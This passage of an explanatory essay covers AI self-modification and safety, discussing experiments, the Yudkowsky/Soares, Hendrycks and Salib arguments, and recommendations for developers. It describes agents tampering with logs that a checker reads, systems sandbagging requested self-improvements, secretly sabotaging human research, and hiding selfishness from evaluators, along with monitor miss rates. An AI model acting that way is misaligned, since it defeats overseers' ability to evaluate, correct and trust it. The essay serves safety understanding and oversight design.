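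Self-modification raised the share of these new tasks that the assistant completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. To compare safety, Das and colleagues searched for tests that the unmodified assistant would pass and the modified one would fail. Self-modified assistants had 316 safety failures in 720 tests and unmodified ones had none, but this comparison is misleading on its own because of how the tests were found. Across all the tasks tried during the search, the modified assistants failed 32% of the time and the unmodified ones 24%. Even this difference probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary use, since the search targeted failures of the modified assistants.

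These agents got better at their tasks but became less safe, so good behaviour does not automatically improve with performance. Carelessness often seems to have been the cause. For example, one assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive information only on request, when it should have done so by default. Failures were less common with GPT 5.6 Luna (30%) than with Kimi K2.5 (61%), so better editors may cause fewer accidents of this kind.

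If changes are biased toward improvement, however, the system keeps improving even when people refuse to select among its changes, which adds a concern beyond accidents. People can stop the improvement only by taking away the system's computing power or its ability to change itself. Until they do, how the system develops depends on the goals its changes serve.

The effect on safety may be easier to predict for some changes than for others. When GPT-4 was new, Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler tentatively argued that changes to a model's training data are riskier than changes to its training algorithm. A faster algorithm seems unlikely to favour one set of values over another, while a model that chooses its successor's data can pass on and strengthen its own tendencies.

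Suppose a model is slightly prejudiced against some group and removes texts it rates as implausible. If each round keeps favourable texts about the group at a rate 10% lower than hostile ones, the ratio of favourable to hostile texts falls to 35% of its original value after ten rounds. It would fall faster if each successor were more prejudiced than the last. This can happen even if no system has the goal of producing a prejudiced successor.

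### Would an AI fix its own flaws?

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against relying on sufficiently capable AI systems to notice and correct such problems. AI systems will probably improve themselves once they can, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with greater ability. But a system judges what counts as a flaw by its existing standards, so one that doesn't care about people has no reason to consider its indifference a flaw.

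The page compares such a system to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, and is probably more dangerous as a result. Some people become kinder as they grow wiser, because they start with human motives that pull them both toward and away from kindness, but an AI's motives could be quite different. Self-repair could even undo its developers' progress. For example, if they had given it something like human curiosity, it might replace this with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

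The best reply is that a system does judge its flaws by its own standards, but this can work in people's favour. If those standards include people being able to correct the system, it will treat a loss of human control as a flaw and try to repair it. The standards don't have to be perfect at the start, as long as self-repair removes errors faster than it adds them.

Suppose each round of self-repair halves the existing error in a system's values and adds one unit of new error. The error then approaches two units, whatever its initial size. If each round instead increases the existing error by 10% and adds one unit, the error grows without limit. Yudkowsky, Soares and those who agree with them expect something like the second case, because a system with flawed standards also uses those standards to judge its repairs.

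The disagreement therefore depends on how close a system's initial standards have to be to human values. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* examines a related worry, that training produces a mix of strange drives that earn high rewards but lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. It calls this worry central to some arguments for pessimism about AI.

Existing experiments can't settle the matter. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, no agent returned to its original level of safety, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. But the agents were not trying to become safer. Das and colleagues' assistants, for instance, received feedback on whether they had completed a task but not on whether they had done so safely. In effect, these agents treated only failed tasks as flaws. To test the reply fairly, researchers would need to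 tell a system to preserve its safety, give it a way to measure that safety, and check whether its repairs hold up over many rounds.

### Would evolution make AI systems selfish?

A different argument for pessimism doesn't depend on what an AI's changes are aimed at. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will tend to produce selfish AI systems whatever their designers want. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, summarizes and criticizes this argument.

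Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three. Companies and governments will adopt the most effective systems to beat their rivals, and Hendrycks expects these systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules.

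"Selfish" here describes a system's effects and not necessarily its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. The AI's behavior counts as selfish because it reduces people's control over AI.

Hendrycks's argument can apply whether or not changes are biased, since random changes also provide variation. It requires that the traits that help AI systems spread are, on the whole, bad for people.

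Boudry and Friederich question that requirement. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds are gentle and obedient because people decided which dogs could reproduce. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are still domesticated. They now write much of the code for their successors, but people decide which models to train and release, and will usually try to reject selfish ones.

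Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Competition between companies could also produce results that none of them wanted. But Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer because customers and regulators demanded it. AI may be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses than a reactor and its workings are harder to understand, but in their view this still wouldn't make selection blind.

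Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development differs from natural evolution because designers can partly predict what a change will do. This is close to saying that the changes are biased toward improvement. But they consider control over selection more important, since a breeder can get gentle dogs even from random mutations. As long as people remain in control, neither side's case depends much on whether changes are biased.

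A bias toward improvement matters more if AI systems "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that a truly Darwinian contest between such systems would be very dangerous. However, they think intelligent systems might well plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. To succeed, the systems would have to make good changes or be good at rejecting bad ones.

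If feral systems can do neither, those best at copying themselves will spread, as Hendrycks fears. If they can, the result depends on their goals, which brings back the problem of systems that fix flaws by their own standards. So a bias toward improvement would weaken the evolutionary argument without making feral systems safe.

Domestication also works only if people can recognize what they are selecting, and a selfish system might pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect deception to build up gradually over generations. Harris's theorem provides a possible reason, because under its assumptions a small reward for deceiving evaluators is enough for deception to build up. Those assumptions are strong, but the theorem does point to a weakness in the comparison with dogs, which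 is that a breeder can see fairly easily whether a dog bites, while an AI system may behave differently when it knows people are watching.

### Would a capable system want to improve itself?

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a system able to improve itself might decide not to. People worry that AI systems more capable than themselves won't share their goals, and an AI considering a more capable successor has the same reason to worry.

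A successor given the same reward may still learn a different goal, one that merely coincided with the reward in training. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When they put it in a place with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and comes to value bending metal. With the same reward, its successor might come to value casting metal instead. The successor might make more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it would be a failure and a rival. Changing its own weights would carry the same risk for the AI. In a reply to objections, Salib adds that a system whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it wouldn't change back. (The Löbian obstacle is a formal version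 of a similar problem.)

According to Salib, whether a system pauses before improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognize the risk of doing so, and to ensure that an improved version keeps its goals. If it can preserve its goals before it recognizes the risk, it never has a reason to pause. If it recognizes the risk first, it will wait until it can preserve its goals.

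Salib considers recognizing the risk the easiest of the three and preserving goals the hardest. If so, systems at about human level would stop improving themselves for a time, and people might use this pause to learn how to give AI systems the right goals. If preserving goals turns out to be easier than self-improvement, people should be able to solve that problem soon too.

Salib's argument implies that a system able to make good changes to itself might still not be biased toward improvement, because a cautious system might make no changes at all. If people ordered it to improve itself, it might even submit poor changes on purpose, so a low average in a test would not prove that it couldn't do better. Salib also suggests that AI systems might secretly interfere with human research to keep people from creating more capable rivals. That might slow a dangerous race, but people also couldn't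 trust their own experiments.

One objection is that some improvements, such as running on faster computers or using a better search tool, carry little risk to a system's goals. These small improvements might help it find a safe way to make larger ones. Salib replies that the safe improvements are less likely to be transformative. He also notes that a much faster system would face different opportunities and tradeoffs, which could change its priorities.

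Second, *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine foom* argues that AI systems would be highly motivated to work out how to preserve their goals. They could leave part of the work to smarter successors, who would care about it at least as much. This might shorten the pause considerably. But a system could trust its first successor with the rest of the work only if that successor already shared its goals, so the argument doesn't explain how the system could create the first successor safely.

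Third, systems that don't care about preserving their goals have no reason to wait. If even one of them can improve itself, it could overtake the cautious ones. Salib suggests that the cautious systems might prevent this by working together. The first systems capable of self-improvement may be few, and they might be able to inspect one another's code. This seems like the weakest part of the argument, because it requires close cooperation among systems that all have reasons to distrust one another.

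Current systems improve AI because people tell them to. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 was not very good at machine learning research. AI agents now do a substantial share of the research at leading companies, and the systems described in earlier sections edited themselves as instructed. Salib predicts a pause only if AI systems can influence the decision, so these examples don't refute him, but they show that self-improvement can advance considerably before an AI's own preferences matter.

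### What developers should do

If progress depends on testing, developers should put the test where the system can't change it. Zhang and colleagues suggest including a part that the system can't modify, which can evaluate the rest and halt it. AIDE²'s hidden evaluation is a partial step towards this.

A hidden test isn't enough if the system produces the evidence the test relies on. In the hallucination experiment, the agents couldn't see the checker, but they could change the log it read. Recording tool use in the surrounding sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran, would have been safer. Recording costs, running time and test results there would also be safer than relying on an agent's own reports.

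The test also has to measure the right thing. Lo and Zhao warn that independent evaluation must keep pace with AI development.

Developers should also record the changes they reject. Otherwise, they can't tell whether changes improve the system on average or only after the test filters out the bad ones. If the average effect of a change rises from −1 to +1 point over a year, withholding the test will no longer keep the system from improving. Rejected changes can also reveal attempts to interfere with the test. One accepted change in a year that disabled a check could be an accident, but 40 similar changes among the rejected ones would suggest that the editor is looking for ways around the test.

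In both cases, developers need to measure safety separately from performance, which is not yet standard practice. *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports no dedicated safety audits of its evolved agents, although the agents ran in isolated containers without network access. Isolation limits the harm an agent can do during an experiment, but it doesn't show how the agent will behave elsewhere.

Comparing each child with its parent can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the refusal rate starts at 99% and falls by 1% of its value per generation, and the developer tests each version with 500 harmful requests. The drop from one generation to the next is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it is easy to mistake for noise. After ten generations, the rate is below 90%, and a comparison with the original system makes the decline obvious. Developers should therefore keep the original and test against it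 regularly.

A fixed set of tests can also miss problems that nobody expected. Pope and colleagues propose collecting many responses from the parent and the child, grouping them by topic automatically, and having another model describe each group. If 90% of the responses in a group come from the child, its behavior has changed in a way that people should look into, even if no test was designed to find that change.

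Das and colleagues monitored the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful responses that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code of a tool it uses, so developers need to inspect the tools as well.

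A safety test may also stop being valid when a system's permissions change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this question for agents that were evaluated under different permissions. An agent that passed its tests when it could only read emails should go through new tests before it is allowed to send emails.

If a system's changes are biased toward improvement, developers also need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on rejecting bad changes. They could require a person's approval before any change takes effect, limit the number of changes between reviews, and keep the ability to withdraw computing power. They also have to examine the system's aims before letting it make changes unsupervised, because afterwards it may be improving by its own standards. These checks slow progress, and they hold back more of it as the changes get better, so companies will be most tempted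 to drop them when a system seems to need them least. Keeping the ability to undo a change slows progress less, but it works only if an earlier version is stored somewhere the system can't alter it.
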